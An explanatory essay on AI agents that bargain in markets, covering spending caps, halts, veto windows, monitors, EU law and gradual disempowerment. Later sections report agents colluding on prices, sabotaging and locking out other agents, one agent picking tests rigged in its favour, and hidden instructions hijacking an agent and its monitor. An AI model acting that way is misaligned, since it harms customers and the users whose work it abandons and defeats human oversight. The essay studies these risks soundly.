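A rate cap limits how many deals an agent can close each minute. Ana's chain closes 1,200 deals a day, which is less than one a minute on average, so a cap of five a minute would seldom block normal trade and would cut the loss to $750. A spending cap works however slowly she responds. If each deal costs $50, a cap of $1,000 an hour stops the agent after 20 deals, with a loss of $300. But it would also block useful purchases on the morning a fridge breaks and she has to replace everything in it.

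Software has to enforce either cap, as with other limits in a mandate, and count money the agent has promised but not yet paid. Knight's position limits ignored outstanding orders, so they could understate the firm's potential losses.

A trading halt reduces the number of minutes an agent spends making bad deals. If software suspends the agent after one minute of unusual buying, Ana loses $300 even if she takes an hour to find out what happened. Knight's staff instead looked for the cause while the system kept trading. Some halts will be false alarms, and one at four in the morning could leave the café without milk. Ana could reduce this risk by having a halted agent place her usual order with her usual supplier.

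### Taking the reward out of speed

Halts and caps address faults. Even when nothing has gone wrong, a slow party can lose out because faster ones act first, and exchanges have tried two ways to prevent that.

A speed bump is a short, deliberate delay. The American stock exchange IEX sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable, which delays them by 350 millionths of a second. If all messages are delayed equally, they still arrive in the same order, so the delay doesn't end the race between traders. IEX uses the time to update the prices of certain orders it already holds, so that a fast trader can't take advantage of an out-of-date price.

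In haggling, a minimum reply time may protect a slow person better than an added delay of the same length. In the alternating-offers model, Ana paid $99.34 because she took 60 seconds over a counteroffer and the seller's agent took one second. If a marketplace added a minute to every counteroffer, the delays would be 120 seconds and 61, so she would get 61/181 of the surplus and pay $86.52. If it instead banned counteroffers for the first minute after each offer, both sides would take 60 seconds and the price would return to $80. These figures are no more reliable than the model. Either rule would make ten rounds of haggling take at least ten minutes.

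*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a more thorough change for financial exchanges. Most exchanges trade continuously and handle messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a firm is offering shares at $10.00 when public news makes them worth $10.10. The firm tries to withdraw its offer while ten rivals try to accept it. If all eleven are equally fast, the firm has one chance in eleven of being first. Otherwise, a rival makes ten cents a share without taking any risk or knowing anything the others don't.

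Each rival therefore has a reason to buy faster equipment, and if all of them do, none gains an advantage. In slides for the NBER, Budish calls the result a "never-ending arms race for speed". Firms that offer shares also tend to quote slightly worse prices to cover what they lose in these races, so ordinary investors pay for those losses.

In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together at a single price. If the news arrives early in the interval, the firm has time to withdraw its offer. If the firm doesn't withdraw it, the rivals have to outbid one another. A bid of $10.05 loses to one of $10.09, and competition pushes the price towards $10.10, so most of the gain now goes to the firm.

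Being a millisecond faster still matters if news comes so late that the faster trader's order arrives before the auction and the slower trader's arrives after it. With auctions every 100 milliseconds, that happens about 1% of the time. Even then, a fast trader has to outbid the other fast traders.

Batching quotes every tenth of a second puts machines on equal terms but doesn't help Ana, who needs a minute to approve a lunch quote. A marketplace would have to choose an interval longer than the slowest people it wants to protect take to respond. It also couldn't set one price for lunches that differ in quality and delivery time, so it would have to send all the quotes together to the customer's agent to compare. Customers in a hurry would have to wait, and might move to a marketplace that doesn't batch.

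### A window that outlasts the response

A veto window lets Ana cancel only the deals that are still inside it when she acts. Suppose she again needs ten minutes to respond to the faulty agent. With a five-minute window, the deals from the first five minutes are already final, and she loses $1,500 (20 deals a minute × $15 × 5 minutes). With a ten-minute window, she can just barely save the full $3,000, provided she can cancel all 200 deals at once. If she has to spend 30 seconds reading each deal first, she needs another 100 minutes.

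A marketplace should therefore make the window long enough for slow responses, not just typical ones. A ten-minute window that opens at three in the morning is useless to someone who wakes at six. Large technology companies can be slow too. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, indicates that the company did not trace the events of 11–13 July to its own agents until 20 July.

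Longer windows cost the other side more. Suppose Ana has a one in ten chance of finding a cheaper seller during the window and cancelling. If she cancels, the first seller loses its $20 gain on an $80 order. That averages $2 an order, and the seller will want to raise its price to compensate. It could instead charge a cancellation fee, but a fee high enough to cover its loss would also discourage her from cancelling mistakes. The window could apply only to mistakes, but then somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake.

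With delayed settlement, the agents agree now but money and goods move later. This makes cancelling much easier, because nobody has to collect goods or chase a refund, but it doesn't give Ana a right to cancel. The seller also has to wait for its money and takes the risk that she can't pay. A platform could reduce that risk by holding her payment until the deal is final, though this would tie up her cash.

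For everyday orders, the simplest solution may be to change when the agents bargain. If the dairy loads its vans at five in the morning, Ana can't review overnight deals before the milk leaves. But her agent doesn't need to bargain overnight, and if it finished by nine in the evening, she could look over the order before going to bed.

### When a deal cannot be undone

Some deals become hard to reverse within seconds because other people have already acted on them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, points out that an organisation can't reverse a commitment to another organisation on its own. By the time it tries, the other side may have shipped the goods or hired subcontractors.

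Suppose Ana's agent mistakenly orders a 200-kilo pallet of coffee beans for $1,200. Within seconds, the seller's agent orders the beans from a roaster, the roaster's agent buys raw beans from an importer, and the importer's agent books a truck. Each of the four contracts allows an hour for cancellation. If Ana cancels after 59 minutes, the seller, roaster and importer have about a minute to cancel their own orders, and any of them that misses its deadline must pay for something it no longer needs. To avoid this, each could wait for its customer's hour to pass before placing its own order. But then the truck booking wouldn't be final for four hours, and each additional contract in the chain would add another hour.

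Resale can also make a deal hard to reverse. Suppose Ana's agent sells a spare espresso machine worth $900 for $90 by mistake, and a minute later the buyer's agent sells it for $700 to another café that knows nothing about the error. American sales law often lets an innocent buyer like this keep the goods. Ana may then be able to claim money from the first buyer, but she can't get the machine back. Information is even harder to recover, because if her agent has disclosed her sales figures, the other side will still know them after the deal is cancelled.

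The possibility of reversal can disrupt a market. During the Flash Crash, trading firms worried, among other things, that exchanges might cancel one side of their trades. Say a firm buys a share at $10 in the crash and resells it at $15. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm still has to deliver a share, which may now cost it $40. This risk gives firms good reason to stop buying just when the market most needs buyers. Clear rules announced beforehand reduce the worry, but they mean refusing to help people whose mistakes fall just outside the rules.

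For goods that change hands quickly, compensation may work better than reversal. The innocent café keeps the espresso machine, and the first buyer, or perhaps the company that supplied the faulty agent, pays Ana for her loss. But she would have to find out who was at fault, and small losses rarely justify the effort.

### Software that watches the deals

Ana could have a second AI system read every deal and alert her to the suspicious ones. Suppose this monitor catches 90% of bad deals and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Of her 1,200 deals a day, 12 are bad, so she gets about 11 correct alerts and 12 false ones. Reading all 23 takes less than 12 minutes, compared with ten hours for reading all 1,200. The monitor can also alert her to a fault within seconds.

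The 90% figure may not hold if the monitor and the agent lack the same information. Suppose half of the 12 bad deals a day happen because the agent lacks the information that Ana needs her milk by seven, and the monitor lacks it too. The monitor then misses all six of those deals and catches 90% of the other six, so it misses 6.6 bad deals a day instead of 1.2. A second monitor without that information would still miss the six milk deals, even if it read them many times.

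An agent and its monitor are likely to share blind spots if they run on the same model. Reid and colleagues expect many organisations to rely on the same few commercial models, so the seller's agent may share those blind spots too. A hidden instruction that takes over Ana's agent could also take over a monitor that reads the same messages. Building the monitor on another company's model would help somewhat. The monitor would probably improve more if it checked evidence such as bank statements, delivery notes and customer complaints instead of the agent's own account of what it did.

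Some checks don't need AI. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate way to compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. On the day of the fault, 212 orders went in and millions came out. A few lines of code could have detected the difference, and the router's fault wouldn't have affected them.

Alerts are also useless if nobody acts on them, as Knight's 97 e-mails show. If Ana is asleep, the monitor needs the power to pause her agent without her. But it probably shouldn't be able to make or cancel deals, because a mistaken pause is usually easier to fix than a mistaken cancellation.

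### Rules for deals between organisations

Ana can put a cap or a monitor on her own agent, but a veto window binds sellers only if they agreed to it. Reid and colleagues sort arrangements by how much common authority governs the agents. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may share a marketplace with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet, where nobody is in charge. Many remedies for bad deals depend on a shared marketplace.

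One of these remedies is a clearance period, during which the people represented can intervene before a transaction becomes final. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. The talks last several days, and partway through, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The company could have caught this during a clearance period, but without one it has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. The agent could also have avoided the problem, more easily, by checking its limit again just before agreeing.

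The framework also recommends that both agents confirm the terms in a fixed format before they commit. This gives people a short record to review and can reveal that the two sides understood the deal differently. However, the two sides can also agree on the same words and mean different things. Both agents might confirm "delivery by 7:00" when Ana means that the milk will be in her fridge by then and the dairy means that it will have left the depot. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that marketplaces also define such terms in advance.

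Another reason they recommend compulsory delays and automatic halts is that many agents may react to a price change at once. If an energy company lowers its price slightly, thousands of customers' agents may switch to it. The company then raises its price to cope with the demand, and the agents all leave for the next supplier. A delay would give companies and regulators time to respond. But if every agent waits the same length of time, they may still all switch together.

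These recommendations come from an analysis of possible failures, not from trials of the remedies. The framework also doesn't directly analyse deals between two consumers' agents, such as the sale of a second-hand bike. On the open internet, sellers would have to accept a clearance period voluntarily, and a seller with plenty of other customers has little reason to.

### What European law requires

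Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely too much on its output, override that output, and stop the system safely. The article does not set a general rule that a person must approve each deal.

An ordinary shopping agent would probably not have to comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but most of the Act's duties cover only high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is meant for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The list doesn't include shopping, but it does include employment, so an agent that screens job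 applicants would probably be covered, as would one that assesses people's credit. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Even if Article 14 did apply to Ana's agent, it would solve only part of her problem. A stop button shortens the time she needs to act, but not the time she needs to notice that something is wrong. The article also regulates AI systems, not the marketplaces where they negotiate, so it wouldn't give her a clearance period or a right to cancel. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's approach to oversight seems ill-suited to systems designed to work largely without people.

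An older European law, the Consumer Rights Directive of 2011, gives some buyers more protection. People who buy something online can usually cancel within 14 days of receiving it, without giving a reason. The directive doesn't mention AI agents, but it presumably still applies when an agent places the order. If Ana and her father lived in the EU, he could return a kettle his agent had bought by mistake. He couldn't return the milk, because the directive excludes goods that spoil quickly. Ana couldn't return anything she had bought for the café, because the directive protects only consumers.

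## Whether people lose influence over the market as a whole

Ana could have a loyal agent, a careful mandate and a right to cancel, and still buy in a market that neither she nor anyone like her can influence. Suppose companies that run AI models need more electricity and outbid everyone else for it. Ana's agent finds her the cheapest tariff available, as she asked, but her bill still doubles because bigger buyers have driven up the prices it can choose from.

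### The pessimistic argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state even if no AI system ever seizes power. Applied to markets in which agents bargain, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Having people oversee agents takes time and money.
2. Companies that drop this oversight take business from companies that keep it.
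3. Prices and terms therefore come to depend on exchanges between agents that nobody reads.
4. People have influence over markets because they own property, do the work, vote, and can refuse to take part.
5. All of this counts for less as agents take over the work, and also the running of the institutions that enforce people's rights.

Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook how much of their influence is a by-product of being needed. Ana can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money. Nobody has to make an economy serve people while people do most of the work (wages take about 60% of American GDP) and most of the spending (about 70%). Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator has to keep many of them content. If agents did this work instead, people would be left with deliberate means of influence, such as votes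 and boycotts, and these might weaken too.

The change could also reinforce itself, because people stop learning skills that AI seems likely to replace. A student who expects agents to do all the buying won't train as a buyer. Ten years later, a company may be unable to find anyone who can check its agent's purchases.

### Making oversight pay

Requiring a person to approve each deal slows an agent down. Spending caps and weekly checks of the totals barely slow it, so a company can keep those and still answer in a second. But they cost money, and Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind, perhaps so far that they can't compete.

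Whether people lose influence over the market as a whole depends on who pays for the agents' mistakes. Suppose two dairies sell to cafés through agents. One spends $1 an order on people who check its agent's deals, and one order in 300 still contains a mistake that costs somebody $300, an average of $1 an order. The other checks nothing, and its agent makes the same mistake in one order in 100, an average of $3 an order. If the dairies never have to pay for the harm, the careless one can undercut its rival by $1. If they pay for all of it, the careful dairy has lower costs, at $2 an order against $3. If the victims recover only a third of their losses, the careless dairy has lower costs again, at $1 an order against $1.33. In this example, the careful dairy has lower costs only when the dairies have to cover more than half the harm they do.

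Liability therefore works best for large, visible losses. It does little about small overcharges, which few people will notice or sue over. It also fails if the careless company goes bankrupt before it pays. Compulsory insurance would help with that, as it does for cars, and an insurer could charge less to companies that check their agents. But the insurer would need to know how often each kind of agent fails, and there is little past data. It would also want claims to be spread out over time, but if thousands of companies use the same model, one mistake could lead to claims against all of them at once.

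If a rule requires every trader to maintain oversight, no trader can lawfully gain an advantage by dropping it. The SEC, for example, requires American brokers to run automatic risk checks before their orders reach an exchange, and fast trading has continued under that rule. The rule didn't guarantee good oversight, since it was already in force when Knight Capital's software failed, and Knight paid a penalty for breaking it.

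Kulveit and colleagues would answer that AI companies have good reason to lobby against such rules, and that competing countries have reason to relax them. That danger is real, but it makes the outcome depend on politics. Competition rewards whatever the law lets companies get away with, so the claim that competition must defeat oversight is too strong.

### Income without understanding

People can also benefit from a market they don't understand. A retired nurse may not know which companies her pension fund owns, let alone how they set their prices, but her pension still arrives every month.

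Tom Davidson makes a similar point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit and colleagues' paper. He argues that wages may disappear, but people will still own capital, and their agents can invest it for them. Even if competition pushes an owner to stop supervising her agents, it gives her no reason to let them keep the profits. If AI systems did earn wages, Davidson thinks newly built systems might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

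He concedes that this protects owners, who may be a small part of the population. Suppose a village of 100 people has an income of $100 a day. All the villagers share $60 of it equally as wages, and the ten who own all the land and machines share the other $40. Each owner gets $4.60 a day and everyone else gets 60 cents. Then agents take over all the work and double the output. All $200 still goes to people, but the owners get $20 each and the other ninety villagers get nothing.

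Davidson thinks this sort of concentration is the more likely danger. He guesses that everybody losing power even though AI works as intended is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't work as intended. Beren Millidge is less confident that ownership protects even the owners. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he accepts that humanity could become a class of rentiers, people who live off what they own, as some hope, but he doesn't think owning capital will be enough to keep people from losing power.

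The nurse doesn't need to understand her fund, because other people watch it for her. Auditors check the accounts, and a court can make a dishonest manager repay what he took. She needs these protections more than a younger worker, who would still have next month's wages if she lost her savings.

### Courts that rely on agents

Suppose her fund owns shares in a dairy, and the dairy's agents move its profits to a company the directors own. They do this through ten thousand contracts that each overpay by a few dollars. To get the money back, somebody has to notice, a judge has to recognise it as theft, and officials have to seize the money. If the auditor, judge and officials all rely on agents built on the same model as the dairy's, a single blind spot in that model could make all of them fail.

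Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI drafting laws, interpreting them and even deciding cases, until the law is too complex for people to use without AI. They also worry about enforcement. Police officers and soldiers can refuse an order, so a government has to be careful what it asks of them. Automated police and weapons would remove that check. The nurse might then hold a valid claim that nobody is willing or able to enforce.

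People can still have power over something they rely on. Judges already depend on experts whose methods they couldn't reproduce. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the means to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. For a court, that would mean that the nurse could ask a human judge to reconsider an agent's ruling, using evidence the agent didn't select, and that officials would obey the judge. A legislature could require this today. Making sure that judges used the power would be harder, since people who approve an agent's work hundreds of times tend to stop reading it.

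### Voting, striking and walking away

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, relies on politics to deal with disempowerment because people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue but doubt that they will decide much. Politicians might depend on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is.

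They also compare the future with rentier states, which get their income from oil or other resources instead of taxing their citizens' work, and so need their citizens' support less. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison but claims that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, a high-income country that pays for extensive public services. The Saudi case supports the narrower conclusion that people can be fairly well off and have very little say.

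The paper's remedy is to tax AI use soon, before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. Kulveit and colleagues describe a problem with such remedies that they call "shifting the burden". If the state taxes AI companies and gives the money to people who no longer earn wages, those people depend more on the state just as the state depends less on them. The tax may be necessary anyway, since ninety villagers without wages need an income from somewhere, but it doesn't restore the leverage they had as workers. Bakers can stop a bakery by going on strike, but not if agents and robots run it.

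People can also lose the power to withdraw without anyone taking it away. Ana's fallback is a wholesaler that sells her order for $100. Suppose every café in town switches to agents to save money, and the wholesaler loses its customers and closes. Her next-best option is a supermarket at $130. Under Nash's rule, her price from a seller who would accept $60 rises from $80 to $95. The owners' choices were individually sensible, but together they weakened every owner's position, including that of any who never used an agent. The loss would stay hidden as long as sellers really competed with each other.

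Kulveit and colleagues may underestimate how much people would resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition", although people have often organised to resist or redirect new technology. Some shops and airlines already resist shopping agents by banning them, though mostly to protect their own business. Jedlička doesn't expect resistance to go smoothly. He thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause serious social conflict, so opposition might change the outcome without making it safe.

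### Krier's replies

Krier relies on three protections: competition between the companies that supply agents, public help for people who can't afford a good one, and a state that guarantees the rules.

Competition could protect Ana from a disloyal agent, as long as she is free to replace it. But it wouldn't help if every agent were loyal and the market still went wrong, as when all the cafés switched and the wholesaler closed.

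For people with little money, Krier suggests vouchers modelled on Swedish school vouchers. They would be generous for things like healthcare, education and democratic decisions, but would not cover a dispute over a parking space. Somebody would have to decide which decisions are important, and Krier dislikes central planning, so he also considers giving everyone a basic allowance of computing power to use as they like. Either scheme would narrow the gap between agents, but even an excellent negotiator couldn't do much for the ninety villagers, who own nothing and whose work nobody needs.

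Krier calls the state a "framework guarantor" that sets and enforces the rules within which agents bargain. But he also expects the state to be "gradually automated". The more automated it becomes, the more it depends on the same technology as the market it is supposed to regulate.

Krier himself raises another objection, which he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu. Coase's argument suggests that people could bargain with their rulers as they do with their neighbours, but no court can hold a ruler to a deal. Suppose a ruler can seize the merchants' ships, which are worth $100 million to the merchants but only $40 million to him, because he doesn't know how to use them. If the merchants paid him $70 million to leave the ships alone, each side would be $30 million better off than after a seizure. But once he has the money, he can take the ships anyway. The merchants expect this, so they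 don't pay, however easy it is to bargain.

Krier answers that agents would make bargains public, and that property with a known price and a recorded owner is harder to steal. Automated audits could also catch corrupt officials. These measures would help where voters can remove a government or soldiers can refuse orders. But a public record of a theft does little by itself if nobody can punish the ruler responsible. He might keep his word so that merchants pay him again next year, but only while he needs their money. Krier's answer therefore works only if people keep some of the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

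### Agents that act together

So far, forty sellers have competed for Ana's order, which has kept her price down even when her own agent haggled badly. If the sellers' agents stopped competing, she would lose that protection.

Economists had seen pricing software do this before language models could bargain. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude. After very long trial and error, they settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and then both gradually raised their prices again. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents built on GPT-4 also reached high prices, with far less trial and error. Small changes in the wording of the agents'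 instructions affected how high the prices went.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) tested newer models in a Bertrand game. Three to eight agents sold the same product at the same wholesale cost to each, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

Suppose three sellers pay $10 for an item and 90 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all three charge $20, each serves 30 customers and makes a profit of $300 a round. If one drops its price by a cent, it gets all 90 customers and makes about $899. The others then have to follow, and the price falls towards $10, where no seller makes a profit. The sellers do best over time if they all stay at $20, but their customers then pay $900 more a round than they would at $10.

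When Anthropic gave the agents a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used a public price list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but matching prices don't prove it, because sellers of identical goods also end up with the same price when they compete hard. Matching at $20 would suggest collusion more strongly than matching just above $10, but Anthropic published no price levels. The agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence.

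These agents followed their instructions to make money, and they did it at the customers' expense. Companies run by people form cartels for the same reason. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents did abandon their instructions. Three copies of the same model each had four hours to rewrite a shared program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others at the start. Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and sabotaged each other's work. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce.

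In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran best. In one, the agent programming in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the losers gave up the jobs their users had assigned them. That was surely better than more sabotage, and the users might have agreed to it, but nobody asked them. In a similar dispute over delivery times, Ana's agent might concede hers under rules it had helped invent. In other runs, the agents asked a human to step in, which would be better when there is time.

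Agents can also do badly together without agreeing on anything. Anthropic had a group of agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Each tried to get its own jobs through, and they began sending requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, but the system accepted only 117 jobs, so nearly everyone's work went undone. Anthropic attributes failures like this partly to how alike the agents are. In a separate experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for their copy of a project. Anthropic expects agents to vary more outside the laboratory, where they come from different companies and know different things, but still less than people do.

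Krier's main reason for preferring markets, which he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that each person knows things that no central planner could. Another result bears on whether groups of agents would use that knowledge. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice, such as whom to hire. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Giving everybody an agent that knows their situation therefore doesn't ensure that the group uses what the agents know. However, the agents discussed and voted instead of trading, so the result doesn't show that prices would fail in the same way.

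### Partly sealed markets

If people can't supervise agents' deals as they happen, they can still decide in advance where agents may trade and how far a failure can spread. This is the main proposal of *Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They call a set of connected markets for agents a sandbox economy, which may arise by accident or by design. The more permeable it is, the more it and the ordinary economy affect each other. The researchers think the world is drifting towards a large, accidental and very permeable sandbox economy, in which something like the Flash Crash could spread directly to people's savings and jobs.

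They expect agents to face pressure to negotiate ever faster, as trading programs did, because users will want the best deals. A separate currency for agents is one way to contain the effects. Suppose Ana's city runs a market for early-morning loading bays. Each business gets 1,000 credits a month, which its agent can trade at any speed, but exchanging credits for dollars requires a person's approval. If Ana's agent malfunctions at three in the morning, it can waste her credits and leave her suppliers parking round the corner until the month ends, but it can't empty her bank account.

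Equal credits also give a café the same buying power as a supermarket, which it wouldn't have in dollars. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who proposed dividing resources by an auction in which everybody starts with the same amount to spend. The auction succeeds if nobody would prefer someone else's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Ana might spend heavily on six o'clock slots while the florist saves for Valentine's Day, and neither would want to swap. Tomašev and colleagues admit that a more capable agent could still bid more cleverly, and that people without agents would need some other way to be heard.

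They also point out that a fully sealed market would be useless, because people want goods like milk, not credits. Every exchange with the outside weakens the seal, and so does growth. A fault in the market for loading bays is a nuisance, but if the city's food, rent and wages all passed through such a market, its collapse would bring down the economy. Sealing also wouldn't prevent collusion, though the operator could look for it more easily because it would see every trade.

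It would be hard to get everybody to use the sealed market. No single company controls how permeable the agent economy is, so changing it takes collective action. If one platform requires approval to exchange credits and another lets agents spend dollars immediately, many customers will choose the convenient one. The same competitive pressure threatens oversight, and a rule that covers all the platforms is the remedy for both. A city that owns its loading bays can easily impose such a rule. Goods that anyone can sell from anywhere would require a national law and perhaps an international agreement.

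### From poverty to catastrophe

People could lose their wealth, their control or their lives in these scenarios, and one loss doesn't automatically lead to the next.

When agents took over the village, ninety people lost their income. If they can still vote, and the law is enforced, they can tax the owners. Taxing half of the owners' $200 a day would pay all hundred villagers $1 a day, more than the 60 cents the ninety used to earn, and each owner would still have $11. The ninety stay poor only if they have also lost political control, perhaps because the owners influence the elections or the tax office answers to someone else.

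People can also grow richer while deciding less and less of what the economy does, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. A comfortable citizen of an oil state without free elections is already in something like that position. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly counts such a loss as permanent only if people have lost their influence over where civilisation is heading and have no realistic way to get it back. A market that nobody can follow doesn't meet that condition if a legislature can still close it and be obeyed.

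The worst case is what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet their basic needs. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to it in which companies use AI widely, people lose their jobs, and then they can't afford to survive. That path leaves out redistribution such as the villagers' tax, which would also have to fail. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI companies might outbid people for land and energy. But landowners gain when land prices rise, so this would starve only people who had no property and no way to make the state help them. For everyone to starve, AI systems or the organisations they run would also have to control the property.

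Davidson doubts that the people who run leading states and AI companies would let that happen to themselves, because there are few of them and they could ask a truthful AI where things were heading. But he describes a way it could go wrong. In this scenario, companies compete by deploying AI that partly pursues its own aims, and customers come to think this is fine. The people who object use less AI and so lose influence, and most others prefer assistants that play down the danger. He finds this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than AI that deliberately seeks power.

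Part of the disagreement is about what "existential catastrophe" means. Kulveit and colleagues count a permanent loss of control as one, even if everyone is comfortable, because humanity could no longer choose its future. Someone who reserves the term for mass death can accept most of their account of the market and still reject that conclusion.

They also disagree about how much time people would have to respond. Davidson argues that people can study and correct a gradual problem as it develops, with AI to help them. Kulveit and colleagues reply in effect that people may not notice the problem, since output and incomes could keep rising throughout. They propose tracking, for example, how much money AI systems spend without supervision and what share of large companies' decisions AI systems make. A town could measure the power to withdraw more directly by paying a few cafés to buy everything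 without agents for a month each year, then publishing how much more it cost them and whether anyone was still willing to sell to them.
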